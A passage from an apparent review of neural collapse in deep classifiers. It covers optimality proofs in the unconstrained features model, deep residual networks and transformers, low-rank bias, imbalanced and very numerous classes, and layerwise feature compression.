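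Zhu and colleagues also tried the substitution on real networks, training a ResNet18 with the penalty on its features and last layer instead of on all its parameters. Collapse proceeded similarly, and test accuracy was 99.57 percent on MNIST and 77.92 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.60 and 78.42 percent under ordinary weight decay.

### Why the features of a class merge

NC1 follows from convexity. A function is convex if its value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex in the scores, and the scores are a linear function of the features. So for fixed weights and biases,

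$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c\big)\ \ge\ \ell\big(W\mu_c+b,\,c\big).$$

Moving every example of a class to the class mean never raises the loss. It also shortens the features on average, because

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_{i,c}\|^2=\|\mu_c\|^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2 .$$

For example, the features $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,-0.5)$ have an average squared length of 1.25, while their mean, $(1,0)$, has a squared length of 1. The difference of 0.25 is the within-class spread, which raises the penalty without lowering the loss. Any arrangement with some spread therefore has a higher sum of loss and penalty than the same arrangement without it, so every optimum has exact variability collapse.

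The argument relies on the penalty. The model of Mixon and colleagues has no penalty, so changing the features in any direction that the weights map to zero leaves the loss unchanged. Many arrangements therefore reach zero loss, and only some of them are collapsed.

### Why the class means form a simplex

The weights and features share the work of producing the scores. Doubling $W$ and halving $H$ leaves the product $WH$ unchanged but changes the penalties. At an optimum the gradients with respect to $W$ and $H$ are both zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the average loss with respect to the scores, then

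$$GH^\top+\lambda_W W=0,\qquad W^\top G+\lambda_H H=0 .$$

Multiplying the first equation by $W^\top$ on the left and the second by $H^\top$ on the right gives two expressions for $W^\top G H^\top$. Setting them equal yields

$$\lambda_W W^\top W=\lambda_H HH^\top .$$

The weights and features must therefore use the same directions of feature space, in the same proportions. Taking the trace of both sides shows that their total penalties are equal.

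The simplex then comes from the symmetry of the loss, which treats all wrong classes alike. The proof in Zhu and colleagues' paper can be condensed as follows. Let the margin $m$ of an example be its correct score minus the average of its wrong scores. Convexity of the exponential function gives

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{z_j-z_c}\Big)\ \ge\ \log\big(1+(C-1)e^{-m}\big),$$

with equality only when all the wrong scores are the same. The expression on the right is itself convex in $m$, so for a given average margin it is lowest when every example has the same margin. When the features have merged into their class means, the average margin is

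$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\langle w_c,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\rangle\ \le\ \frac{\|W\|_F\,\|M\|_F}{C-1},$$

where $M$ is the matrix of uncentred class means. The biases cancel out of this average. The upper limit depends only on the total size of the weights and means. Reaching it requires each weight vector to be proportional to its class mean and the means to add up to zero.

The training objective therefore reaches its minimum only when the weights are proportional to the class means, the scores for the wrong classes are equal, and the margins are equal. Zhu and colleagues show that the biases must then be equal too. Every pair of weight vectors has the same inner product. Since the vectors add up to zero, they also have the same length, and the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so they form the simplex.

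If three class means of length one lie at 0, 90 and 180 degrees in a plane, and each weight vector equals its class mean, the average loss is 0.46. Spacing the means evenly, 120 degrees apart, lowers the loss to 0.37 without changing the size of the weights or features.

The strength of the penalties determines how large the simplex is. Minimising the cost over its size gives every training example a correct-class probability of

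$$1-(C-1)\sqrt{N\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,,$$

as long as this is above $1/C$. With ten classes of 5,000 examples, $\lambda_W=0.01$ and $\lambda_H=0.00001$, the probability is 0.80. Weaker penalties bring it closer to 1 without changing the angles. If the penalties are so strong that the formula gives $1/C$ or less, the cheapest solution is to set all weights and features to zero, and the model then guesses.

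### From the best arrangement to the one training reaches

Gradient descent might not reach the arrangement with the lowest loss, because it moves downhill from a random start and could stop at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but higher than at the global minimum. Zhu and colleagues proved that their model has no such local minima when there are more feature dimensions than classes. Every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum, where the classes form a simplex, or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

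The same structure appears with one weight $w$ and one feature $h$. Take the cost

$$(1-wh)^2+0.1\,(w^2+h^2).$$

At $w=h=0$ the gradient is zero and the cost is 1. Moving $w$ and $h$ in opposite directions raises the cost, while moving them in the same direction lowers it, so the origin is a saddle. The only minima are at $w=h=0.95$ and $w=h=-0.95$, and both have the same cost. Likewise, in the full model, the cost is the same for every orientation of the simplex in feature space.

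The proof works with the product $Z=WH$. For a given $Z$, the smallest total penalty on $W$ and $H$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ times the sum of the singular values of $Z$. With this penalty, the loss is convex in $Z$ and the biases, so it has no bad local minima in those variables. Zhu and colleagues then used the spare feature dimension to find a downhill direction at every non-optimal point. Earlier results on optimisation imply that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles, so in this model it should reach collapse.

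They found that SGD, Adam and a second-order method called LBFGS all led to collapse in a ResNet18, and concluded that the choice of optimizer matters little. Zhao and colleagues' later results for AdamW limit that conclusion. AdamW's decoupled weight decay does not follow the gradient of a penalised loss, so the theorem does not cover it.

Mixon and colleagues studied a model in which optimality alone doesn't explain collapse, because some of the optimal solutions are not collapsed. They ran gradient descent with three classes, three examples per class and 15 features. The closer the random starting point was to zero, the closer training came to a collapsed solution.

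Their explanation has two stages. In the first, the weights and features are small, so the equations of training are approximately linear. One part of the initial weights and features grows in proportion to $e^{\sqrt N t}$ over time $t$. In this part, all the features of a class equal its weight vector up to a common scale, and the weight vectors add up to zero. Under the linear equations, everything else grows by a factor of at most $e^{1/(C\sqrt N)}$, which is about 1.21 in their experiment. So if the initial weights and features are small enough, this part dominates before the approximation breaks down.

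In the second stage, the strength $s$ of the weights in each direction (an eigenvalue of $WW^\top$) follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s\,\big(\sqrt N-s\big).$$

The $C-1$ directions start with different random strengths, but all grow and level off at $\sqrt N$. Because the directions end with equal strength, the weight vectors form a simplex. Mixon and colleagues proved this second stage only for training that begins exactly in the matched arrangement. For ordinary random starts, they had experimental evidence and left the full path of training as an open problem.

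### A model without data

The main objection to all these derivations is that they leave out the data. The unconstrained features model predicts the same geometry for handwritten digits, photographs in a thousand classes and randomly assigned labels.

Zhu and colleagues tested the last case by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet18s of different widths. Sufficiently wide networks memorised the random labels and also collapsed. Narrower ones made more training errors and collapsed less. The result supports the model for networks with enough capacity to place features freely. It also means collapse on the training set is not evidence that a network has learned anything true about its inputs.

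The prediction is less accurate across real datasets. The model's optimum has an NC1 of exactly zero, whereas the 2020 networks collapsed far less on ImageNet than on MNIST. Nothing in the model makes one dataset harder than another. Fang and colleagues reply that the data affect the model indirectly, through the cap on feature size. But under a single cap, all arrangements of the same total size are equally easy to produce. In a real network, separating two nearly identical images takes larger weights than separating two very different ones, so the difficulty of producing an arrangement depends on which examples have to move where. Training also adjusts the network's parameters rather than the features themselves, so the features may follow a different path than in the model.

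*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves collapse for complete networks, including their inputs. The networks it covers end in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. Variability collapse requires a low training error and "balanced" linear layers, meaning that neighbouring weight matrices use the same directions to the same extent, as $W$ and $H$ do at the optimum of the simplified model. When the layers are balanced, the features between them vary only in directions that the final layer uses, so any difference between two features changes the scores. If examples of the same class have nearly identical scores, their features must therefore be nearly identical too.

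To prove that class means are at right angles to one another and aligned with the weights, Jacot and colleagues also need the features entering the linear part to be well conditioned, meaning that no direction is vastly weaker than another. Means of equal length at right angles become a simplex after centring. They show that gradient descent with weight decay achieves low error and balance if the first layer is wide, but they prove good conditioning only for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable under large learning rates. Their NC1 result therefore applies to training under these conditions, but their result for the full geometry also requires training to end at one of those solutions. The theorem does not cover standard image classifiers, because they have only one linear layer after the last nonlinearity.

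### Deep residual networks and transformers

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, took a different approach to the data. In both of these architectures, each block adds its output to its input, through what engineers call a residual connection. The paper's central theorem assumes the following:

- The network uses layer normalisation, which centres each feature vector and rescales it to a fixed length.
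- Each block (in a transformer, the part of each block that follows attention) has one linear layer and a ReLU.
- Weight decay has a fixed strength and applies to all weight matrices except those that first encode the input.
- The classes are equally large, and the loss is cross-entropy or squared error.
- All training inputs to a ResNet are different. For a transformer, identical contexts always have the same label.
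- The features have at least four dimensions in a ResNet. In a transformer they have at least $2V+2$, where $V$ is the number of distinct tokens, although the proof could manage with fewer.

Under these conditions every global optimum is approximately collapsed, and its distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks. The optimal weight vectors form a simplex for cross-entropy, but they are at right angles for squared error without a bias in the last layer.

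The proof rests on the fact that a deep residual network can move features very cheaply. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by $e^a$. If each of $L$ blocks multiplies it by $1+a/L$, the result approaches $e^a$ as $L$ grows, and the sum of the squared weights is

$$L\left(\frac aL\right)^2=\frac{a^2}{L}.$$

For $a=1$ this is 0.1 with ten blocks and 0.01 with a hundred. Súkeník and colleagues extend the idea to a whole training set with a network that moves one example at a time along a curve towards its target, while the others stay still. With enough blocks, the total penalty for these movements approaches zero. Only the last layer's penalty remains, and the problem reduces to a version of the unconstrained features model in which every feature vector has the same length. The data still affect the optimum at any given depth, but their influence fades as depth grows. The construction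 shows only that a solution with a low penalty exists, and a trained network might not move its features this way.

The theorem is weaker for blocks with two linear layers, the usual design in transformers. Such a block changes the features by the product of two weights, so each weight must be about $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the sum of squares no longer shrinks with depth. Súkeník and colleagues prove collapse in this case only if weight decay in all layers but the last decreases faster than $1/\log L$ as the network gets deeper.

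With constant weight decay, the optimum does not approach perfect collapse for some datasets. If the inputs are already within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of collapse, removing the remaining spread improves the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, but the weights needed to do so increase the weight decay penalty by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the added penalty is larger than the improvement. How much collapse is optimal in such networks remains an open question.

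Súkeník and colleagues tested whether depth has the predicted effect on networks that gradient descent finds. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and transformers on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative. The networks had 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 or 34 blocks and 64 features. Each configuration ran for 5,000 epochs with five random seeds. Weight decay was 0.005 for blocks with one linear layer and $0.005/L$ for those with two.

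The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 all improved with depth, on both images and text. In the deeper networks, especially the ResNets, they fell roughly as a power of the number of blocks, as the theory predicts. They hardly changed with depth in a ResNet with two linear layers per block and a constant weight decay of 0.0025, which also fits the theory. The language evidence is weaker than the image evidence because some of the transformers trained unstably on IMDB, and the results include only the runs that converged. IMDB also has only two classes, so the centred class means are equal and opposite by definition and automatically form a simplex.

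The theorem's condition on labels holds for tasks such as sentiment classification but fails when a language model learns to predict the next token, because the same context can have many continuations. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect ordinary neural collapse in that case.

### When fewer directions are cheaper

In networks without residual connections, however, depth can make collapse suboptimal. Theorists have extended the unconstrained features model by adding several layers with weight decay after the free features, and asked whether collapse is still optimal in every layer. Earlier papers proved that it is, but only in special cases such as two layers or two classes. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed that in the general case the optimal solutions have a lower rank than collapsed ones, meaning that the features and weights use fewer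 than the $C-1$ directions of a simplex.

The reason is that weight decay on a long chain of matrices penalises the number of directions more than the strength of each. If $D$ linear layers multiply to a matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$, the smallest possible sum of their squared weights is $D$ times

$$\sum_k \sigma_k^{2/D}.$$

With two matrices, this is the sum of the singular values. As $D$ grows, the power $2/D$ approaches zero, so each nonzero term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the number of directions in use.

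Consider ten classes, and suppose that each correct score must exceed every wrong score by at least 10. A simplex achieves this with nine singular values of 10. Ten class means evenly spaced around a circle can do the same in only two directions. Neighbouring classes are just 36 degrees apart, so the scores have to be much larger, with two singular values of about 262. The sum for each arrangement is:

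| Number of matrices $D$ | Simplex, nine directions | Circle, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 524 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 6.1 |

The simplex has a far lower regularization penalty than the circle with two matrices, as in the original model, but the circle has the lower penalty with five or more. The circle's cross-entropy loss is also slightly lower, because only two wrong classes come as close as the margin of 10 allows.

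Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proved that deep models trained with cross-entropy have the same bias. As depth increases, the number of non-negligible singular values at the global optimum stays below a fixed bound. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem because a residual block with all its weights at zero passes its input on unchanged. The optimal deep residual model therefore copies the original model's solution and sets the weights in the remaining layers to zero, so extra depth adds no bias toward using fewer directions.

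In plain networks, training may therefore not reach the optimum. Súkeník and colleagues report that gradient descent found low-rank solutions in experiments with both the simplified model and real data. Yet full collapse is common in practice. Garrod and Keating attribute this to the loss landscape, where collapsed solutions are more common than other points with zero gradient. On this account, training often ends in a symmetric arrangement because there are more ways to reach it, even when a less symmetric one would have a lower loss.

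## What happens when classes are unequal or too numerous?

The theories so far assume that all classes are equally large and that the feature space has enough dimensions for a simplex. Many datasets break one or both assumptions. Fang and colleagues note that in OntoNotes, a text collection with each word's part of speech marked, the largest classes can have over a hundred times as many words as the smallest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* that face recognition may involve more than 85,000 people. The networks used for it often have only about 512 features.

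### Small classes that merge

Fang and colleagues studied datasets with two class sizes. Each large class has $n_A$ examples and each small class has $n_B$, so the imbalance ratio is $R=n_A/n_B$. In their simplified model of the last layer, the features of each class still merge into the class mean, but the weight vectors lose their symmetry. As $R$ grows, the angles between the weight vectors of the small classes shrink, and at a finite ratio these vectors become identical. The network then assigns the small classes equal probabilities for every input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. Their proof covers only the limit of infinite $R$, and they found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically.

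*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) gives an explicit threshold for the penalized version of the model. To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that two small classes have merged, so that every example from either class gets the same score for both.

1. Separate them slightly, by raising each example's correct score by $\delta$ and lowering its score for the other small class by $\delta$. The loss of each example falls by about $\delta$, so the average loss over all $n$ training examples falls by $2n_B\delta/n$.
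2. This change adds a new direction to the matrix of scores, with a singular value of $2\sqrt{n_B}\,\delta$. The penalty is $\lambda=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ times the sum of the singular values, so it rises by $2\lambda\sqrt{n_B}\,\delta$.
3. Separating the classes lowers the total cost only if

$$\frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{n}>\lambda .$$

The benefit of separating a class is proportional to its number of examples, but the added penalty is proportional only to the square root of that number, so separation stops being worthwhile for small classes first. Adding examples to the large classes increases $n$, which makes separating the small classes even less worthwhile. For example, with five classes of 5,000 examples, five small classes, and the penalties used earlier ($\lambda_W=0.01$ and $\lambda_H=0.00001$), the small classes merge when each has 64 examples or fewer, a large-to-small ratio of about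 78 or more. With a strong enough penalty, even the large classes merge. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives a threshold for every class when the features cannot be negative, as after a ReLU.

Fang and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG and ResNet18 networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They made three, five or seven of the ten classes large and removed examples from the others. The cosine between the small classes' weight vectors rose to 1 as the ratio of large to small class sizes increased. For a VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the model predicted the ratio at which this happened very accurately, although its size limits came from the trained networks. With stronger weight decay, the vectors merged at a lower ratio. In ResNet18 with seven large classes, they merged only at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000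 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one or two training images per small class.

A second experiment kept the small classes at five or six images each and made the large classes either the same size or a thousand times larger. Test accuracy on the small classes was lower with the larger dataset, even though they had no fewer training images.

### The geometry under a weak penalty

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) studied what replaces the simplex when classes are unequal but the network still classifies every training example correctly. They looked for the smallest weights and features that make each correct score at least 1 higher than every wrong score. They proved that when classes come in two sizes and features have at least $C-1$ dimensions, the optimal scores don't depend on the imbalance. Each correct score is $1-1/C$ and each wrong score is $-1/C$. These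 scores form the centred label matrix $\hat Z$, which has one row per class and one column per training example.

The imbalance affects how the weights and features share the work of producing those scores. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. If $\hat Z=V\Lambda U^\top$, where $\Lambda$ holds the strengths, then

$$WH=\hat Z,\qquad WW^\top=V\Lambda V^\top,\qquad H^\top H=U\Lambda U^\top .$$

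The last two matrices contain all the inner products among the weight vectors and among the features, so they determine every length and angle. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call this arrangement simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI.

Take two large classes of seven examples each and two small classes of one example each. $\hat Z$ has four rows and 16 columns, and it varies in three directions:

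| Contrast between classes | Pattern across the four classes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One large class and the other | $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ |
| Large classes and small classes | $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ | 2 |
| One small class and the other | $(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 |

To get the inner product of two weight vectors, multiply the two classes' entries in each pattern, multiply by the strength, and add up. For the two small classes this gives $2\cdot\tfrac14-1\cdot\tfrac12=0$, so their weight vectors are at right angles. For class means, divide by the strength instead of multiplying. The results are:

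| | Weight vectors | Class means |
|---|---|---|
| Length, large classes | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Length, small classes | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Angle between the two large classes | 116.8° | 101.8° |
| Angle between the two small classes | 90.0° | 126.9° |
| Angle between a large and a small class | 111.7° | 106.4° |

In a simplex, all the angles would be 109.5 degrees. Here, the small classes' weight vectors are closer together than that, and their class means are farther apart. The large classes have long weight vectors and short features because the penalty includes the features of a large class seven times but its weight vector only once. Self-duality also fails, because the angle between the weight vector and the class mean is 7.5 degrees for a large class and 18.4 degrees for a small one. With equal class sizes, all three strengths would be the same, and both sets of vectors would form the simplex.

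As the ratio grows, the angle between the small classes' weight vectors shrinks slowly. With four classes, it is 56 degrees at a ratio of 100 and 33 degrees at 1,000, and it reaches zero only as the ratio goes to infinity. SELI is the limit as the penalty vanishes, so this result is consistent with minority collapse, which occurs under a fixed penalty and leaves training errors on the small classes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also proved that, with three or more unequal classes, no positive penalty produces SELI exactly. When the classes are equal, the simplex is optimal at any penalty weak enough to keep the weights from vanishing.

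The prediction was tested by training ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with five large and five small classes. Each version had 25,250 images, and the large classes were 1, 5, 10 or 100 times the size of the small ones. Over 350 epochs the networks moved towards SELI and ended closer to it than to the simplex. The match was worse at a ratio of 100, and worse for the features than for the weights. SELI therefore predicts the direction of the distortion well, but it describes a finished network less exactly than the simplex does for balanced data. The theorem does not cover more varied class sizes, though researchers still use SELI as a reference for them. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), a study of next-token prediction, adopts it as the best-known stand-in for such cases.

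### Restoring the balance

The most common remedy is oversampling, which repeats the examples of small classes during training. In the model of Fang and colleagues, repeating each of these examples $R$ times makes all the angles equal again. On FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000, each small class has only six different images. With five large classes, oversampling raised VGG11's test accuracy on the small classes from 20.3 to 57.2 percent, but with seven large classes, it raised ResNet18's only from 5.5 to 8.1 percent. These figures are somewhat favourable because they use whichever of four repetition rates gave the best test accuracy. The best rate was never 1,000, which fully equalises the classes. Symmetric weights alone evidently can't make up for having so few different images.

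Changing the loss has a similar effect to repeating examples. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) averages the loss within each class and then across classes, so every class counts equally. It proves that minimising this loss leads to the standard simplex for any class sizes, as long as each class has at least one example.

*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) proposes fixing the weight vectors at the corners of a simplex and training only the features, with a new loss. The small classes' weight vectors can't merge because they never move, and training takes less computation because the last layer needs no updates. But the fixed vectors can't grow along with the features, as trained ones usually do. This limits the size of the gradient, so features that are already long may change too slowly.

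### When the simplex no longer fits

Because its corners span $C-1$ dimensions, a simplex fits into $p$ feature dimensions only if there are at most $p+1$ classes. For larger numbers of classes, Liu and colleagues proposed a generalised neural collapse. The features of each class still merge, and the weight vectors still align with the class means, but the means spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. They call this hyperspherical uniformity and measure it with an energy that is high when points are close together, as for electric charges that repel each other. One version adds up the inverse squared distances:

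$$\sum_{c\neq c'}\frac{1}{\|\hat\mu_c-\hat\mu_{c'}\|^2},$$

where $\hat\mu_c$ is the centred mean of class $c$, scaled to length one. When a simplex fits, it has the lowest energy. With exactly $2p$ classes, the best arrangement puts one class at each end of every coordinate axis, which in three dimensions gives the six corners of an octahedron. As the number of classes grows without limit, the points approach a uniform distribution over the sphere.

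Experiments tested the idea by shrinking the feature space. A network with two features, trained on three of the MNIST digits, arranged them in a triangle. With all ten digits, the class means spread out around a circle, and the average energy per pair ended close to the theoretical minimum of 0.917. Other networks, trained on CIFAR-100, had 64 or 128 features. A hundred-class simplex fits into 128 dimensions, so only the 64-feature network tests the generalisation. The energy of its class means fell to a low value. Its weight vectors also had low energy, but this is weaker evidence because random starting weights are already spread almost evenly in 64 dimensions.

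### The largest smallest margin

Jiang and colleagues arrived at a different measure of spread by starting from the loss. They studied networks in which all features and weight vectors have length one, a common choice for tasks with very many classes. The scores are divided by a number called the temperature before they enter the cross-entropy. At a low temperature, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss, so training tries to make the smallest margin as large as possible. For given weights, the best margin available to class $c$ is

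$$\max_{\|h\|=1}\ \min_{j\neq c}\ \langle w_c-w_j,\,h\rangle=\operatorname{dist}\big(w_c,\ \operatorname{conv}\{w_j:j\neq c\}\big).$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $w_c$ to the convex hull of the other weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The optimal weights maximise the smallest of these distances, an arrangement Jiang and colleagues call a softmax code. In a plane, the best distance is 1.5 for three classes, 1 for four and 0.19 for ten. A simplex in nine dimensions gives ten classes a distance of 1.11.

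Jiang and colleagues proved that the optimal weights always form a softmax code as the temperature approaches zero, and that a class's features merge if its distance from the rest equals the smallest such distance. Classes with larger distances have room to spare and may keep some variation. Self-duality holds exactly when softmax codes also maximise the smallest distance between pairs of points, provided neither arrangement leaves any class with room to spare. They conjecture that the two problems have the same solutions, but proved it only in two dimensions or when a simplex fits.

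The tests also used small feature spaces. Networks with ten features learned to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the 200 of Tiny-ImageNet, and networks with 512 features learned to identify 10,000 people from face photographs. In each case, the measures of within-class spread, margin and self-duality moved towards their predicted values. This required a low temperature, and on the face data the smallest distance kept growing as the temperature fell.

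When Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two features on 30 classes, using ordinary weight decay instead of fixing the feature lengths, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven spacing. The weight vectors pointed along the means, but the ratio of their lengths varied between classes. The unconstrained features model gave the same result, so the network's limited capacity was not the cause. Even spacing, as hypothesised by Liu and colleagues, is therefore a sound prediction for networks with normalised features, but with weight decay alone it can fail when there are many more classes than dimensions. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) does derive a uniform arrangement, the Grassmannian frame, which minimises the largest cosine between any two classes, but according to Jiang and colleagues, its analysis assumes a particular choice of weight decay.

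*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) finds that collapse continues just beyond the simplex cases, but with different geometric figures. *CÆNL* (2026) gives the range as $p+2\le C\le 2p$. The best possible distance throughout this range is 1, and several arrangements can achieve it. With five classes in three dimensions, one is an octahedron with a corner missing, and another is a triangle around the equator with a point at each pole. Both are softmax codes, but the inverse-square energy, counting each pair once, is 4.5 for the first and 4.25 for the second, so what counts as "evenly spread" depends on the measure.

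### Similar classes as neighbours

All pairs of classes are equally far apart in a simplex, so it doesn't matter which class is at which corner. When there are too many classes to form a simplex, some pairs must be closer than others. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two features on cars, trucks, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The best arrangement is a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs ended up on neighbouring corners.

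Jiang and colleagues then fixed the weight vectors in advance. Test accuracy was 89.95 percent with cats and dogs on opposite corners, and 91.90 or 92.13 percent with them on adjacent corners. The gap grew with six classes: separating the three similar pairs gave 86.37 percent, compared with 91.60 and 91.95 percent for two other arrangements. A fixed classifier is therefore riskier when a simplex doesn't fit, since accuracy can drop if classes are poorly assigned to the vectors. They suggest using a running average of the class means as the weights instead, which performed about as well as trained weights on CIFAR-100 with 20 features.

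### Several labels or wrong labels

Some images carry more than one label, such as a photograph of a bird and a cat. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) reports that images with a single label still form a simplex, while images with both labels gather at a separate point, a scaled average of the bird and cat means. In the three-class triangle, that average is $(m_1+m_2)/2=-m_3/2$, which points directly away from the third class. NC1 can therefore approach zero if each combination of labels counts as its own class, but not if all images with a bird count as one class, because those that also show a cat gather at a different point.

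Wrong labels make the features of each class cluster less tightly. To memorise a cat labelled "dog", a network has to move that image's features away from those of similar images. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports that memorising such examples degrades collapse, an effect it calls dilation. Its model also explains why label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, helps networks trained on noisy data generalise better. Sufficiently wide networks still collapsed on CIFAR-10 when every label was random, but those networks could tell the images apart. If the same input appears under two different labels, the network gives it the same features both times, so NC1 cannot reach zero while the two class means remain distinct.

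## How do features become compressed from layer to layer?

Neural collapse describes the features in the last layer, but a deep network builds those features gradually. Researchers can track this process by applying the same measurements to the output of every layer. In image classifiers, the early layers mostly separate the classes, and the later ones mostly discard variation that isn't needed to tell them apart.

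### Expansion, then compression

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the output of one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. If the probe classifies the training images accurately, the classes are linearly separable at that layer. Numerical rank counts the directions in which the features extend noticeably. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of singular values, counted from the largest down, whose sum exceeds 95 percent of the total.

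In an eight-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose quickly in the first layers and then levelled off near 100 percent. The numerical rank of the features also rose at first, but then fell from layer to layer. The early layers spread the images over more directions, which makes it possible to separate the classes with flat boundaries, and the later layers remove many of those directions.

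Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, call the early part of a network the extractor and the later part the tunnel. The tunnel starts at the layer where a probe reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Number of layers | Start on CIFAR-10 | Start on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | layer 4 | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
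| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank in the tunnel fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The division is less sharp in ResNet-34, where the rank stayed higher and a 98 percent threshold moves the start of the CIFAR-10 tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29.

The task seems to determine how many layers the extractor needs. When Masarczyk and colleagues made fully connected networks deeper, the tunnel still began at layer 4, so the extra layers only lengthened it. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. In VGG-19, switching to CINIC-10, a larger dataset that also has ten classes, made no difference.

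The tunnel forms long before the terminal phase. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. The weights of those layers then changed much less than the extractor's, but the changes still mattered, because resetting the tunnel to its initial weights badly damaged accuracy.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how much each layer contributes. They used a quantity called separation fuzziness, which is the NC1 measure multiplied by the number of classes:

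$$F_l=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_W^l(\Sigma_B^l)^\dagger\big),$$

where $l$ is the layer and $l=0$ is the raw input. In trained networks they found that

$$F_l\approx\rho^{\,l}F_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

Each layer multiplies the fuzziness by the same factor, $\rho$, so its logarithm falls linearly with depth. For a 20-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818. The fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell roughly 45-fold over the 19 hidden layers.

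In nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, the logarithm of the fuzziness fell in a nearly straight line from layer to layer, with a correlation of −0.997 or stronger. But the networks were small, with 100 units per layer, and were trained on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. He and Su also chose, for each network, the learning rate that gave the best fit to the law.

Before training, fuzziness can increase with depth. The lower layers learn to reduce it first, and the upper layers catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the law was already clear at epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, while the fuzziness of the last layer kept changing until after epoch 400. Each layer therefore reduces fuzziness by about the same factor well before the last layer finishes collapsing.

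The law also held approximately in the convolutional networks VGG and AlexNet. In residual networks it appeared only when He and Su counted each block as one step, and it was weaker in ResNet18. The law was often unclear without batch normalisation. It did not appear in BERT after fine-tuning on sentiment classification. He and Su suggest that BERT's layers learn features of individual tokens rather than of whole sentences, so a similar law for language models may need a different measure.

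He and Su also argue that equal progress makes a network robust. Suppose two layers reduce the fuzziness to a sixteenth, each multiplying it by $\tfrac14$. If a disturbance to the weights adds 0.01 to both factors, the product rises from 0.0625 to 0.0676. With factors of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac18$, it would rise to 0.0689. They assume that the disturbance changes every factor by the same amount, though they consider this improbable.

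Their evidence on test accuracy is weak. They trained one 20-layer network normally and another in two stages, first the lower half and then the upper half. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. The normally trained network followed the law more closely and had higher test accuracy, 23.85 percent compared with 19.67. But the training procedure could have caused both differences, and both networks classified test images poorly.

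Equal progress across layers also depends on how a network is trained. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) treats it as one case among several. The paper finds that with strong nonlinearity and little training noise, the deeper layers do most of the separation, while enough noise shifts it to the shallower ones.

### Linear layers as a model of deep layers

He and Su did not explain why their law holds. Wang and colleagues studied the question using deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Such a network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so it can't separate classes that are not already linearly separable. But once the early layers of an ordinary network have made the classes linearly separable, a linear map is enough to finish the task.

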